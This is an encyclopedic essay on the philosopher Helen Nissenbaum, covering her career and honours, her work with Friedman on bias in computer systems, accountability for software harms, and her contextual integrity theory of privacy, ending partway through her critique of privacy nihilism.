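# Helen Nissenbaum: career, collaborators, books and ideas

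## Education, academic posts and honours

Helen Nissenbaum is a philosopher who studies the ethics and politics of digital technology. She is the Andrew H. and Ann R. Tisch Professor of Information Science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, and the founding director of its Digital Life Initiative, a research programme on technology and society. Her best-known idea is contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, as UT Austin's interview with her, *‘People conflate privacy with secrecy’* (2024), puts it. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient gives up no privacy by telling a doctor about an illness, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by telling their employer.

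Philosophers read Nissenbaum for her position on what privacy is and why it deserves protection. Lawyers and regulators use her work to argue about what companies may do with personal data. Computer scientists have written papers with her, and some have built browser tools with her that frustrate online tracking. *Helen Nissenbaum*, a profile by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public-interest group in Washington, mentions publications in journals of six fields, including philosophy, law, media studies and computer science.

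### From the philosophy of emotion to computer ethics

Nissenbaum took an honours degree in philosophy and mathematics at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa and a doctorate in philosophy at Stanford University, according to *Helen Nissenbaum*, her profile at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. Between the two she earned a master's degree in education at Stanford. She then became a postdoctoral research affiliate at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI), where philosophers, linguists and computer scientists worked together on meaning and reasoning, though her first book was about emotion.

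CSLI published Nissenbaum's *Emotion and Focus* in 1985. Some bibliographies date it to 1986, but the publisher's catalogue, the distributor (University of Chicago Press) and the author's note to Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* all give 1985.

The 164-page book is about a problem that philosophers call object directedness. Emotions, unlike headaches, are usually about something: people are afraid of a dog, angry with a brother or proud of a garden. This feature is familiar but hard to analyse. The object of an emotion need not exist, since a child can fear a ghost. Nor is the object always the cause, since a woman may be angry with her son because she slept badly.

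Nissenbaum first sets out four conditions on object directedness and works through earlier views, from David Hume's in the eighteenth century to those of modern philosophers such as Anthony Kenny and Robert Solomon. In her third chapter, "Disbanding the Project", she separates the "many faces" of object directedness, which other writers had tried to define as one feature, and considers arguments against treating an emotion as a relation between a person and a thing. The second part of the book covers patterns in emotional life, which are made up of thinking, action, feeling and salience (what stands out to a person). The last part covers focus and intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way mental states are about things.

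Her aim was to find the conception of emotion in common sense and ordinary talk. This places her starting point in analytic philosophy of mind and language, where philosophers often study a concept by looking at how people use it. None of the chapters concerns computers, but something of that method seems to survive in her later account of privacy. There too she begins from expectations people already hold and refuses to reduce a many-sided notion to one ingredient, such as secrecy. The two works were written decades apart, however, and the similarity may not mean that the first influenced the second.

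Nissenbaum's turn to computing became visible in the 1990s, when she edited the collection *Computers, Ethics, and Social Values* (1995) with Deborah G. Johnson, a philosopher who had helped establish computer ethics as a subject. EPIC notes that she was also associate director of Princeton's University Center for Human Values before she moved to New York. The Center supports work on ethical questions across the university's departments, so the job put her among political theorists and lawyers as well as philosophers.

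She was still at Princeton when she, Johnson, Jeroen van den Hoven and Lucas Introna launched the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. All four signed the founding statement, which the publisher lists as van den Hoven, Introna, Johnson and colleagues' *Editorial* (1999). Nissenbaum emailed the text that June, and Tripathi (2000), in *14.0541 ethics & IT; children teaching IT*, reposted it to a mailing list for humanities scholars. The editors conceded that nobody had asked for a field of "automobile, microwave, laser, washing machine, or telephone ethics". They justified a new journal by arguing that information technology was altering moral concepts themselves, including privacy and responsibility, and that no existing journal on the technology dealt explicitly with its ethics.

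They also described a disagreement within the young field. Some people held that ethics is about human beings, so the technology is irrelevant to it. Others thought computers were changing the world so deeply that they raised unprecedented moral problems. The four editors took no side and offered the journal as a place to debate the question. Nissenbaum's later work on privacy falls somewhere between the two positions. In her view, new technology does upset settled arrangements, but the standards for judging it come largely from older practices such as medicine and schooling.

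In the first issue, Hubert Dreyfus drew on Kierkegaard's attack on the press to argue that the internet encourages idle curiosity at the expense of commitment. Kathleen Wallace defended anonymity despite its risks, and Luciano Floridi proposed that anything made of information has some moral worth. The editors also listed subjects they hoped to cover, including the ethics of artificial intelligence, privacy and surveillance, the accountability of information systems, and the values that designers embed in them. The last three read like a description of Nissenbaum's research for the next quarter of a century. The publisher's *Editors* page names her as a co-editor but lists her at New York University, which she has since left.

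### New York University and Cornell Tech

At New York University Nissenbaum was professor of media, culture and communication, and of computer science. She was also a senior faculty fellow of the law school's Information Law Institute, and by 2014 she was its director. Few academic philosophers have a job that spans media, computer science and law. Hers gave her daily colleagues in the fields her subject touched, and her co-authors reflect this. When EPIC wrote its profile of her, she had three books and a fourth on the way. *Helen Nissenbaum*, a Platform Cooperativism Consortium biography from later in her New York University years, credits her with writing or editing seven, including one on values in digital games with the game designer Mary Flanagan.

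Grants paid for much of this, and for younger researchers. In November 2008 the privacy scholar Michael Zimmer, in *Helen Nissenbaum*, advertised a postdoctoral position with her on several projects about privacy, security and the social side of networking, all funded by the National Science Foundation. Zimmer had also worked with her and warmly recommended the experience.

Every account of Nissenbaum's funding lists the National Science Foundation. Other backers include the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the federal office that coordinates health information technology, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The Knight First Amendment Institute also names the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. EPIC adds the Department of Homeland Security. Security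 agencies finance a good deal of university research on computer security, which shares many problems with privacy, so their support for a critic of surveillance is less odd than it may seem. According to the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics, the funded work includes research on online trust and security and studies of values in search engines, facial recognition and health information systems.

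Nissenbaum then moved to Cornell Tech, a graduate technology campus, where she holds a chair in information science, a field that covers both building computer systems and studying their effects on people. The Digital Life Initiative started there in 2017 to study how society and digital technology affect each other. It runs a seminar series and awards fellowships to doctoral students whose interests include ethics, politics and the quality of life in digital societies. *Protecting Privacy and Dissent in an Age of Authoritarianism and AI*, a Tech Policy Press podcast interview from July 2025, introduces Nissenbaum as the Initiative's director, and there is no sign of a successor since.

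The career of one of her doctoral students suggests what the move changed. Benjamin Laufer came to Cornell Tech in 2021 with a Princeton engineering degree and two years' experience as a data scientist at a scooter-rental company. Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg supervised him jointly, and he held one of the Initiative's fellowships in 2022. His CV lists four papers with Nissenbaum from 2022 and 2023. One is about accountability for algorithms, and another is about the moral assumptions engineers make, often without noticing, when they choose a quantity for a computer to maximise. A third, written with Kleinberg and the sociologist Karen Levy, is about how people behave when they know someone is evaluating them. The fourth is about how algorithms affect social trust. Laufer's other papers include game-theoretic models of AI regulation. He has since finished the doctorate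 and become a senior applied scientist at Microsoft, where he studies the networks of companies, models and platforms that shape AI, according to Microsoft's page *Benjamin Laufer*.

Nissenbaum was the sole author of a monograph analysing emotion, which she wrote at Stanford. Later, at Cornell Tech, she published at computing conferences, usually with several co-authors and often with students who could do the mathematics.

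### Honours and advisory roles

The American Philosophical Association gave Nissenbaum her first major prize, the 2014 Barwise Prize, for "significant and sustained contributions to areas relevant to philosophy and computing". The news site Daily Nous reported the award in November 2014 in *More APA Prize Announcements* (2014). The prize recognises lifelong work in areas ranging from the use of computers in teaching philosophy to the philosophy of artificial intelligence and computer ethics. It is named after the logician Jon Barwise, the first director of CSLI, the centre where Nissenbaum had held her postdoctoral post.

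The field was small, and the profession later honoured most of the people who had started the argument about computer ethics in the 1990s for that work. *The Covey Award*, a page of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP), lists the winners of both prizes. Johnson, Nissenbaum's fellow editor, had won the Barwise Prize in 2004. Dreyfus, James Moor and Floridi, who all wrote for the first issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*, won it in 2005, 2006 and 2009.

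In 2021 Nissenbaum received the Covey Award, which that international association gives to senior scholars with a long record of innovative research in computing and philosophy. The award commemorates Preston K. Covey, a former head of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University (University of Edinburgh, *Philosophy Professor honoured with prestigious award*, 2022). The association gave its prize for early-career researchers that year to Carissa Véliz, so both of its research awards went to philosophers working on privacy, which had once been a marginal subject in philosophy departments.

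In July 2017 the business and economics faculty of Leuphana University in Lüneburg, Germany, made Nissenbaum an honorary doctor of political science. In the ceremony's programme, Leuphana University's *Dies Academicus 2017* (2017), the faculty praised her for showing that sharing data and protecting privacy do not fundamentally conflict, provided that everyone involved keeps to the norms of the context. It also credited her with the point that anonymising personal data does not by itself settle what privacy requires of a computer system. It commended her practical work on the browser tools and her advice to the Obama administration, where she contributed to recommendations for the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices consumer privacy in the United States. The programme gives her affiliation as New York University, but the university's press release after the ceremony gives it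 as Cornell Tech, so the move was probably recent.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a research centre that brings AI researchers together with people from other fields, had also made Nissenbaum a distinguished fellow by the time of its *2020 Annual Report* (2021). HAI does not publish its reasons for choosing individual fellows. Most of those on its *Distinguished Fellows* page are leading AI researchers or technology executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis. Nissenbaum and the late Daniel Dennett are the only career philosophers listed.

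In September 2018, the German business-software company SAP appointed Nissenbaum to an outside panel on AI ethics. It was the first such panel at a European technology company, according to TelecomTV's *SAP becomes first European tech company to create ethics advisory panel*. SAP had just adopted AI principles that committed it to avoiding bias, protecting privacy and keeping its systems transparent. TDWI's *SAP Creates Ethics Advisory Panel for AI* (2018) reports five initial members. The others included Peter Dabrock, a theologian, and Henning Kagermann, a former chief executive of SAP, so not every member was an outsider. Nissenbaum was the only one of the five with decades of published work on bias and privacy in computer systems.

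She began that work by asking how designers build bias into computer systems and who must answer for the harm those systems do. She turned to contextual integrity because she was dissatisfied with theories that equate privacy with secrecy or personal control. She also doubted that people can meaningfully consent to online tracking, so she came to defend obfuscation, which means deliberately producing misleading data to make surveillance less useful.

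## Bias, values in design and accountability in computing and AI

### Three kinds of bias

In the early 1990s Nissenbaum began working with Batya Friedman, a computer scientist who studies how human values enter the design of technology. Their paper "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996) opens with airline bookings. In the 1980s American travel agents found flights mainly through two booking systems, Sabre and Apollo, which belonged to American Airlines and United Airlines. Both systems ranked a journey higher if one airline flew every leg. A traveller who flew American from Phoenix to New York and changed there for London would see American's transatlantic flight listed above British Airways', although changing planes was equally inconvenient either way. Each screen showed only a few flights, and agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen. Foreign airlines with few routes within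 the United States lost business for reasons unrelated to their service.

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly. It is fair for a credit program to turn down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, but unfair to give low ratings to people with ethnic surnames. A random glitch that spoils one such person's credit report is an error, not a bias, because it follows no pattern. A fault can also follow a pattern without being a bias. In the 1991 Gulf War, the longer an American Patriot missile system ran, the less accurately it tracked incoming missiles, and 28 Americans died at Dhahran as a result. Friedman and Nissenbaum leave that case out of their analysis because nobody was treating one group less fairly than another.

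They then sort biases by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from individuals, and usually predates the system. Their examples include educational software that appealed more to boys than to girls because its makers had absorbed their culture's assumptions. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, or from the way a designer turns a human matter into a formal procedure. A program that orders the takeoff queue alphabetically by airline will always favour the same companies. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, often because the users differ from those the designer had in mind. A cash machine that relies on written instructions works badly in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

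Each kind of bias needs a different remedy. A designer can find an alphabetical rule by reading the code, but must know where a bank will install the cash machine to find the problem with it. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed judging computer systems by their freedom from bias as well as their reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the three categories in describing how algorithmic bias became an academic field in the late 1990s. Machine learning has since created a new way for pre-existing bias to enter systems. Much bias now comes from historical data that record biased human decisions, as a 2023 essay on the Blog of the APA notes with reference to the 1996 paper. A bank's engineers may build a biased loan program without being prejudiced themselves if they train it on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers.

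### Values in design, from search engines to games

In 1995 Nissenbaum and Deborah Johnson edited the textbook *Computers, Ethics, and Social Values*. Brey (1998) cites it as an example of work on how computers affect privacy, equality and working life, and objects that such work usually takes the design of computer systems for granted, discussing how people should use or regulate them but seldom whether they should have been built differently. The objection applies less to Nissenbaum, who had been publishing on bias with Friedman since 1993. When Friedman edited a volume on human values in design, she put their bias paper first and Nissenbaum's paper on accountability second (contents list, CSLI Publications). The approach became known as values in design, the study of how technical choices favour some moral and political values over others, and of how to make those choices deliberately.

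Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued in *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, that search engines raise political issues as well as technical ones. Engines systematically left out certain sites and kinds of site, by design or by accident, and gave prominence to others. To reach a reader, a page first had to be in an engine's index, and in 1999 no engine covered more than about 16% of the web. The page then had to rank high enough for someone to notice it, and ranking pages by the number of links to them helped sites that were already well known. Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that competition would solve the problem, since people cannot complain about pages they have never seen. They wanted search companies to disclose their rules for indexing and ranking, though disclosure also helps site owners who want to manipulate the results.

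Ten years later, Granka's *The Politics of Search* (2010), which Google lists among its own research, reviewed which of these worries were still relevant and called for new ways to measure diversity online. *Does Google shape what we know?*, a chapter from UCL's digital press, rejects more of the argument. It argues that search engines only channel attention towards material that other people have made, and that users collectively determine the outcome. But this does not refute the 2000 article, because if earlier users' choices decide what later users see, popular sites stay popular, which is one of the effects that worried Introna and Nissenbaum. Channelling attention also gives search engines considerable power when most people look no further than the first few results.

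With the game designer Mary Flanagan, Nissenbaum moved from criticising finished systems to helping people build new ones. Games suit this work because their rules reward some actions and punish others, so a designer can hardly avoid taking a position on what players should do. One early project was RAPUNSEL, a game to teach programming to middle-school girls. The team wanted to encourage cooperation, among other values, so it let players share the code they had written.

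*Values at Play in Digital Games* (2014) sets out the method that grew from this work. It has three parts, which a team repeats as the game develops:

- **Discovery:** The team identifies the values at stake. They may come from the designers, from the people who pay for the game, from its stated purpose or from the wider society.
- **Implementation:** The team turns those values into features of the game. Flanagan and Nissenbaum list fifteen elements that can carry values, including the story, the characters, the rewards, the point of view and the rules for dealing with other players.
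- **Verification:** The team tests whether the values survived, for example by watching people play.

Verification is the hardest part because players use games in ways their makers never intended. A reward for sharing code may lead players to cooperate, or to trade worthless code for points. The method also doesn't determine which values a team should promote. It can show that a game rewards obedience, but deciding whether obedience is a good thing to teach a child requires ordinary moral argument.

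### Who answers when a computer does harm

While working on bias, Nissenbaum also asked who answers for a system's effects. She published a first version of her argument in 1994, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), and a fuller one, "Accountability in a Computerized Society", in 1996. The 1994 version begins with a teacher asking who hit her with a spitball. A boy who raises his hand has answered for what he did, even though nobody yet knows whether he was aiming at her or whether his classmates put him up to it.

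The argument starts from the claim that people who must answer for harm try hardest to prevent it. For the conditions of blame, Nissenbaum turned to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is to blame for a harm if their action caused it and the action was faulty. Her own claim is that the way companies make and sell software, together with the way people talk about it, hides both the cause and the fault. Harm then looks like a natural disaster, and people sympathise with the victims without asking anyone to answer for it. She did not think computers made this inevitable. She blamed four barriers:

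- **Many hands:** So many people and organisations contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose action caused the harm.
- **Bugs:** Programmers describe errors as an unavoidable part of software, so nobody seems to be at fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** People blame the machine and look no further for a human cause.
- **Ownership without liability:** Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while using licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

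Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, identified a timing fault as one cause. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, the program registered only part of the change. The machine could then fire a beam of X-ray strength without the equipment that normally weakens and spreads it.

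Many hands contributed to the deaths. A programmer wrote the faulty code, drawing on software from earlier models. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left out the hardware safety locks used in an earlier model and relied on the program instead. Operators saw error messages every day and learned to carry on despite them. The earlier model had the same timing fault, but its locks kept patients safe, so calling the fault a bug misleadingly makes the deaths sound like bad luck. The computer was the immediate cause, but blaming it draws attention away from the decision to leave out the locks.

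The fourth barrier fits the case less well. The manufacturer had sold a medical device, not a program with a disclaimer, and victims sued. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on who was at fault. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site that uses the accidents to explain Nissenbaum's barriers, the US Food and Drug Administration afterwards restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

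According to an essay by the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, which Weckert also reprints, Leveson concluded that responsibility for the accidents could not be assigned because so many people had played a part. Nissenbaum replied that to give up on blame in complex cases is to accept "agentless mishaps and a general erosion of accountability". Gotterbarn agreed with her and suggested that people give up too soon because they look for one culprit, whose guilt would clear everyone else, when several people can be responsible to different degrees.

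The settlements show why Nissenbaum separates accountability from liability. Liability is a duty to compensate a victim, and a company can pay without explaining or admitting anything. Blame is a judgement that someone's faulty action caused the harm. Accountability is the obligation to come forward and answer, which the boy in the classroom meets before anyone has decided how much he is to blame. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that people often treat these as the same. Considering only who must pay leaves out much of what responsibility involves.

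### The barriers in machine learning

About 25 years later, Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to the argument in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). They found that all four barriers remained and that machine learning had made them harder to overcome.

Building and running a model now involves more hands than before. One group chooses the data and defines the task, another picks a type of model, others train and compare versions, and others monitor the chosen one once it is in use. Many teams start with a general-purpose model that a large technology company has trained, and that model is itself the work of many hands. If it does harm in a hospital, its maker can blame the hospital for misusing it, and the hospital can blame the maker for never explaining its limits.

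Machine learning has changed how developers can use bugs as an excuse. In 1996 it was often plain that a company called an error a bug to dodge blame. But machine-learning systems are statistical, and even a good one makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, the developers can truthfully say that they always expected errors in 6% of cases. But people chose to release the program at that level of accuracy, and the figure does not explain why this particular patient went undiagnosed. The developers can also switch between excuses, calling the mistake a bug if someone rejects the overall accuracy as a justification, and saying that the program is performing as promised if someone rejects that.

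Developers may also blame chance, for example when changing the order of a model's training examples alters how well it detects tumours. Talk of "intelligent" systems and "accountable algorithms" can shift blame away from people too, because it suggests that software could bear it. Nissenbaum had compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but has no intentions. Companies also blame users, and Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving system. Firms cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and they take ownership of the data that pass through their servers without clear rules on who is liable for theft.

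As a remedy, the four authors draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship. One party must explain itself to another, called a forum, which can question it, judge it and sometimes impose sanctions. A society therefore has to settle who must answer, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. This moves some of the emphasis from finding the guilty person after an accident to naming the answerable people beforehand. In principle, every one of the many hands could have to answer. The authors recommend standards of care and audits for each stage of development, instead of a single audit at the end. They also favour strict liability for some harms, which makes the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even if nobody proves fault.

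They take some encouragement from research on fairness, where many computer scientists traced discrimination to biased data and looked for ways to train fair models despite that bias, rather than dismissing discrimination as a bug or as inherent in machine learning. They want to see the same attitude towards privacy violations and manipulation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly answer for a system that nobody fully understands. The less people can control or intervene in what a machine does, he argued, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible, which creates a "responsibility gap". Cooper and colleagues answer that tracing harm through models with many makers is "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier".

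That seems too confident as a general claim. Records and audits can show who supplied which component, but they may not show why a large model gave a particular answer, and Feinberg's test requires both a cause and a fault. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim, though. A company that releases a system it cannot predict has still made a decision, and it can answer for that decision even when no one can explain the output. Strict liability would also compensate the victim. Matthias's gap may then be limited to cases in which everyone took proper care and harm followed anyway. Someone can still explain what happened and pay compensation in those cases, but perhaps nobody deserves blame.

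### Hidden choices in AI systems

In her recent work on AI, Nissenbaum looks for value choices where engineers see only mathematics. "Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments" (2023), written with Benjamin Laufer and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, is about optimisation, the method at the centre of most machine learning. An engineer describes the possible decisions as values of x, picks a function f(x) that scores them, and has a computer find the best-scoring x within certain limits. The answer looks objective because anyone who runs the same calculation will get the same result.

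The value judgements come earlier, when people decide what the program should optimise and within what limits. Suppose a city uses a program to decide where to station its ambulances. If the program minimises the average response time, it may leave a remote district with a very long wait because few people live there. Adding a rule that nobody should wait more than 20 minutes helps that district but makes the average worse. Mathematics can't determine which version is right. Whether a value belongs in the score, in the limits or nowhere is a moral choice, and Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum count mistakes about it as the first of six problems that engineers tend to neglect. The others include defining a problem too narrowly, overlooking people whose goals differ from those of the system's commissioner, and measuring the wrong thing. They also warn against treating the word "optimal" as a justification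 in itself.

In "Rethinking Optimization" (2025), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum use the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in a decision, to work out whom an optimisation has affected and how. Economists usually treat such effects one at a time. The three researchers combine economists' methods with systems thinking, which studies how the parts of a complex arrangement act on one another, because one side effect may feed another and eventually change the original problem. They trace bad outcomes to ignorance, error and the pursuit of short-term goals. Engineers can use this approach to look for people they have left out, but someone must still decide how much each effect should count.

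In 2021 Nissenbaum and four colleagues studied Facebook's tool for describing photographs to blind people. Leaving race and gender out of a description withholds information that sighted users can see, but including them requires software to guess a person's identity from their appearance. The researchers compared Facebook's policy with the practice of museums, where staff write descriptions by hand, and found no easy solution. More accurate software would not resolve the dilemma, because the dispute is partly about whether anyone should infer race or gender from a picture.

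In 2024 Nissenbaum published a three-page essay, "AI Safety: A Poisoned Chalice?", in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. The scope of the term "AI safety" is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which does not respond to her directly, argues that the term should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It opposes defining the field more narrowly, either by catastrophic risks from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering. Under the broad definition, work on bias and privacy belongs to the same field as work on catastrophic risks.

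That would bring much of Nissenbaum's research into the field, though not quite on the terms she and Friedman chose. They excluded the Patriot failure at Dhahran, a clear case of harm, because it involved no unfairness. Nissenbaum also argues for accountability, which reducing injuries does not ensure. A company could make its systems much safer and still have nobody who must answer to the few people they injure.

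## Contextual integrity, her theory of privacy

### Privacy in public

In the 1990s most writers on privacy concentrated on intimate information and on protected places such as the home. Nissenbaum thought they had neglected a problem she called privacy in public. Shop staff can see the contents of a shopping basket, other drivers can see when a car passes a toll booth, and neighbours can see the price of a house. But a company that collects thousands of such facts about one person can work out things that no onlooker knew. In a 1998 article Nissenbaum wrote that "out of worthless bits of information we may sew assemblages" of great value. Engelmann and Nissenbaum quote the line again, in connection with AI, in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025).

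If privacy is secrecy, people lose it only when others learn what they had kept hidden, so the shopper has lost nothing. Data brokers have used this reasoning for decades to justify compiling dossiers from public records. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, and OpenAI have also defended their collection of personal data by saying the data is publicly available.

A rival theory defines privacy as control, a person's right to decide who learns what about them. It explains the shopper's complaint better, because she never agreed to the dossier, but it gives odd results in other cases. A doctor who must report a case of tuberculosis to the health authorities takes the decision away from the patient, yet few people would call the report a violation of privacy if the authorities shared it with no one else. And people who click "I agree" without reading the terms have exercised only nominal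 control.

### Contexts and their norms

Nissenbaum set out her alternative in a law review article, "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004), and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2009). In her account, social life consists of distinct contexts, such as health care, education, politics and commerce. Each has its own roles, purposes and values, and its own norms that determine which flows of information are appropriate. Patients answer a doctor's questions about how much they drink, but would resent the same questions from a bank clerk.

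The 2004 article divides the norms into two kinds. Norms of appropriateness concern what people may reveal in a context, and norms of distribution concern who may pass it on to whom. In the book, Nissenbaum instead describes every norm by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes from one party to another. Consent is one of many transmission principles. Another is reciprocity, which friends usually expect when they confide in each other, whereas a patient who confides in a doctor doesn't expect to hear about the doctor's health.

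A description that omits any of the five is incomplete. It must also state the capacity in which each person acts, because a doctor may hear about an illness as the patient's physician or as the patient's sister, and different norms apply to each role.

### From a broken norm to a verdict

Suppose a man tells a doctor at a new clinic that he has epilepsy. The clinic later passes his diagnosis to an advertising network, which helps companies choose who sees their advertisements.

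| Parameter | First flow | Second flow |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The clinic |
| Recipient | His doctor | An advertising network |
| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | For payment, to target advertisements |

The next step is to identify the context and its established norms. The context here is health care, where doctors keep a diagnosis confidential but share it with others treating the patient. The first flow follows these norms. The second has a different sender, recipient and transmission principle, and no norm of health care permits that combination, so Nissenbaum would count it as a violation on its face. A law based only on the type of information would treat the two flows alike, since both carry the same sensitive fact.

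Under Nissenbaum's theory, though, a practice that breaks a norm is not always wrong. In the book, she considers the objection that judging practices only by existing norms would rule out every new practice and protect every old one, however bad. She therefore favors established norms by default but allows a new flow of information to replace them if it proves better on two counts.

The first count is general moral and political values, including harm, fairness, freedom and the balance of power. The sale brings the clinic money, so it might lower its fees, and the man may see an advertisement for a useful drug. But an employer who obtains the data could refuse to hire him, and he has no practical way of finding out who holds it.

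The second is the purpose of the context. Health care exists to treat illness, and patients who expect clinics to sell their diagnoses have a reason to hide their symptoms. A man who conceals his seizures may get the wrong treatment. The sale therefore fails on both counts. Ticking a consent box would have changed only the transmission principle, and the flow would still have to pass the same evaluation.

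Now suppose the clinic sends the diagnosis to researchers comparing epilepsy drugs. This brings in a new recipient and a new transmission principle, so it may break the old norm too. But the research could improve treatment, and strict rules could stop the researchers from using the data for anything else. The new flow may well be justified, and in time people may come to expect it.

### Norms in formal logic

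Nissenbaum and three computer scientists, Adam Barth, Anupam Datta and John Mitchell, turned part of the theory into mathematics in "Privacy and Contextual Integrity: Framework and Applications" (2006). They treated each flow as a message from one party to another, containing some attribute of a subject, and wrote norms as formulas about who may send what. In simplified notation, a rule that a clinic may give a diagnosis to a researcher only if the patient has already agreed looks like this:

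clinic(p₁) ∧ researcher(p₂) ∧ patient(q) ∧ t = diagnosis → earlier(agreed(q))

Here p₁ is the sender, p₂ the recipient, q the subject and t the type of information. The part after the arrow, the transmission principle, refers to the past, so the authors used temporal logic, which can express "at some earlier time" and "eventually" as well as "and" and "if". They also distinguished norms that permit a flow from norms that restrict it. A message complies if at least one permissive norm allows it and it breaks none of the restrictive ones.

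The notation made it possible to calculate whether a policy contradicts itself, whether one policy is stricter than another, and whether a sequence of messages complies with a policy. Some duties arise later, such as telling patients about a disclosure after it happens, so the authors distinguished actions that break no rule at the time from actions that also leave every later duty possible to fulfil. They showed that their notation could express central parts of American laws on medical records, financial data and children's privacy online.

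The logic covers only half of Nissenbaum's method. Once someone has written a norm down, a computer can determine that the clinic's sale breaks it, but the formulas do not address whether the norm serves the purposes of health care.

### "Context" at the Federal Trade Commission

In March 2012 the Federal Trade Commission published "Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change", its recommendations to lawmakers and businesses. Nextgov's *The philosopher whose fingerprints are all over the FTC's new approach*, the opening of an article from *The Atlantic*, credits Nissenbaum with a vital role in changing how American regulators thought about consumer data. As a measure of her success, it notes that the word "context" appears 85 times in the Commission's report.

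That is good evidence that policymakers in Washington had picked up her vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they had picked up her theory. The Commission recommended that companies not have to offer people a choice about uses of their data that fit the context of the transaction or of the company's relationship with the customer. It used "context" to mean dealings between a business and a consumer, whereas Nissenbaum means a sphere of social life with its own purposes, which can count against what a business wants. The Commission also used context mainly to decide when a company must offer a choice, but in Nissenbaum's theory a choice doesn't by itself make a flow of information appropriate.

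The White House had adopted a principle of "respect for context" in its own privacy proposals a month earlier. Nissenbaum returned to the phrase in a 2015 paper, where she explained that "context" could mean a technical platform, an industry, a business model or a social domain. If it means a business model, a company that makes its money by selling data respects the context whenever it sells data. She argued that only defining context as a social domain would improve the protection of privacy.

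### Contested norms and missing ones

The sociologist James Rule objected in "Contextual Integrity and its Discontents" (2019) that people often disagree about the norms of a context. When they do, studying the context will not reveal one right answer, and whoever applies the theory may simply be choosing a side. For example, some people think it is acceptable for an insurer to ask about genetic tests, while others find the question outrageous.

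Nissenbaum can reply that existing opinion is only her starting point, because a norm is legitimate only if it supports the purposes and values of its context. But people disagree about purposes too. An insurer has little need of a genetic test if insurance exists to share misfortune, but the test is highly relevant if the purpose is to charge each customer according to risk. The theory helps to identify that disagreement but does not resolve it, so a good part of Rule's objection still holds.

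The philosopher Alexandra Prégent (2025) raised the problem of technologies too new to have settled norms. Schools have no settled norms for software that guesses pupils' moods from their faces, so there may be nothing to compare it with. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that norms do not cover every flow of information, and that it can be indeterminate whether a flow is appropriate. They add that a flow can be legitimate or illegitimate even without an established norm, so one can evaluate the software directly by asking whether it helps children to learn. But the answer depends on the software's effects, which people know least about when a technology is new.

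Waiting for norms to settle is also risky because companies can influence what people expect. At PrivaCI (2026), a symposium for researchers who work with the theory, Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which an organisation uses misleading design to make a questionable information flow seem normal. Apthorpe proposed combining contextual integrity with data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. A company may define its purpose too broadly or manipulate its customers' expectations, but doing both without being noticed is harder.

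Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed nineteen American high-school students about the software their schools use. Most were comfortable with sharing academic data for academic purposes, but about half felt uneasy about software that monitors devices and behaviour. Because the students had to use the software, their apparent acceptance of some practices may reflect a lack of alternatives more than a shared norm.

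### The case against privacy nihilism

AI has made the problem of privacy in public worse, because software can now search ordinary data for hints about health, politics or sexuality. Some scholars have responded with what Engelmann and Nissenbaum call privacy nihilism. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI can infer any fact about a person from almost any data about them.
2. Privacy law gives special protection to certain categories of data, such as medical records.
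3. If anyone can infer the protected facts from unprotected data, the categories protect nobody.
4. Theorists and lawmakers should therefore abandon the categories.

The second premise is largely true of the United States, the European Union, Canada and China. Engelmann and Nissenbaum direct most of their criticism at the first. They argue that many famous demonstrations of AI's powers depend on "conceptual overfitting", forcing a complex idea to fit whatever data are convenient. They trace it through three stages of building a model.

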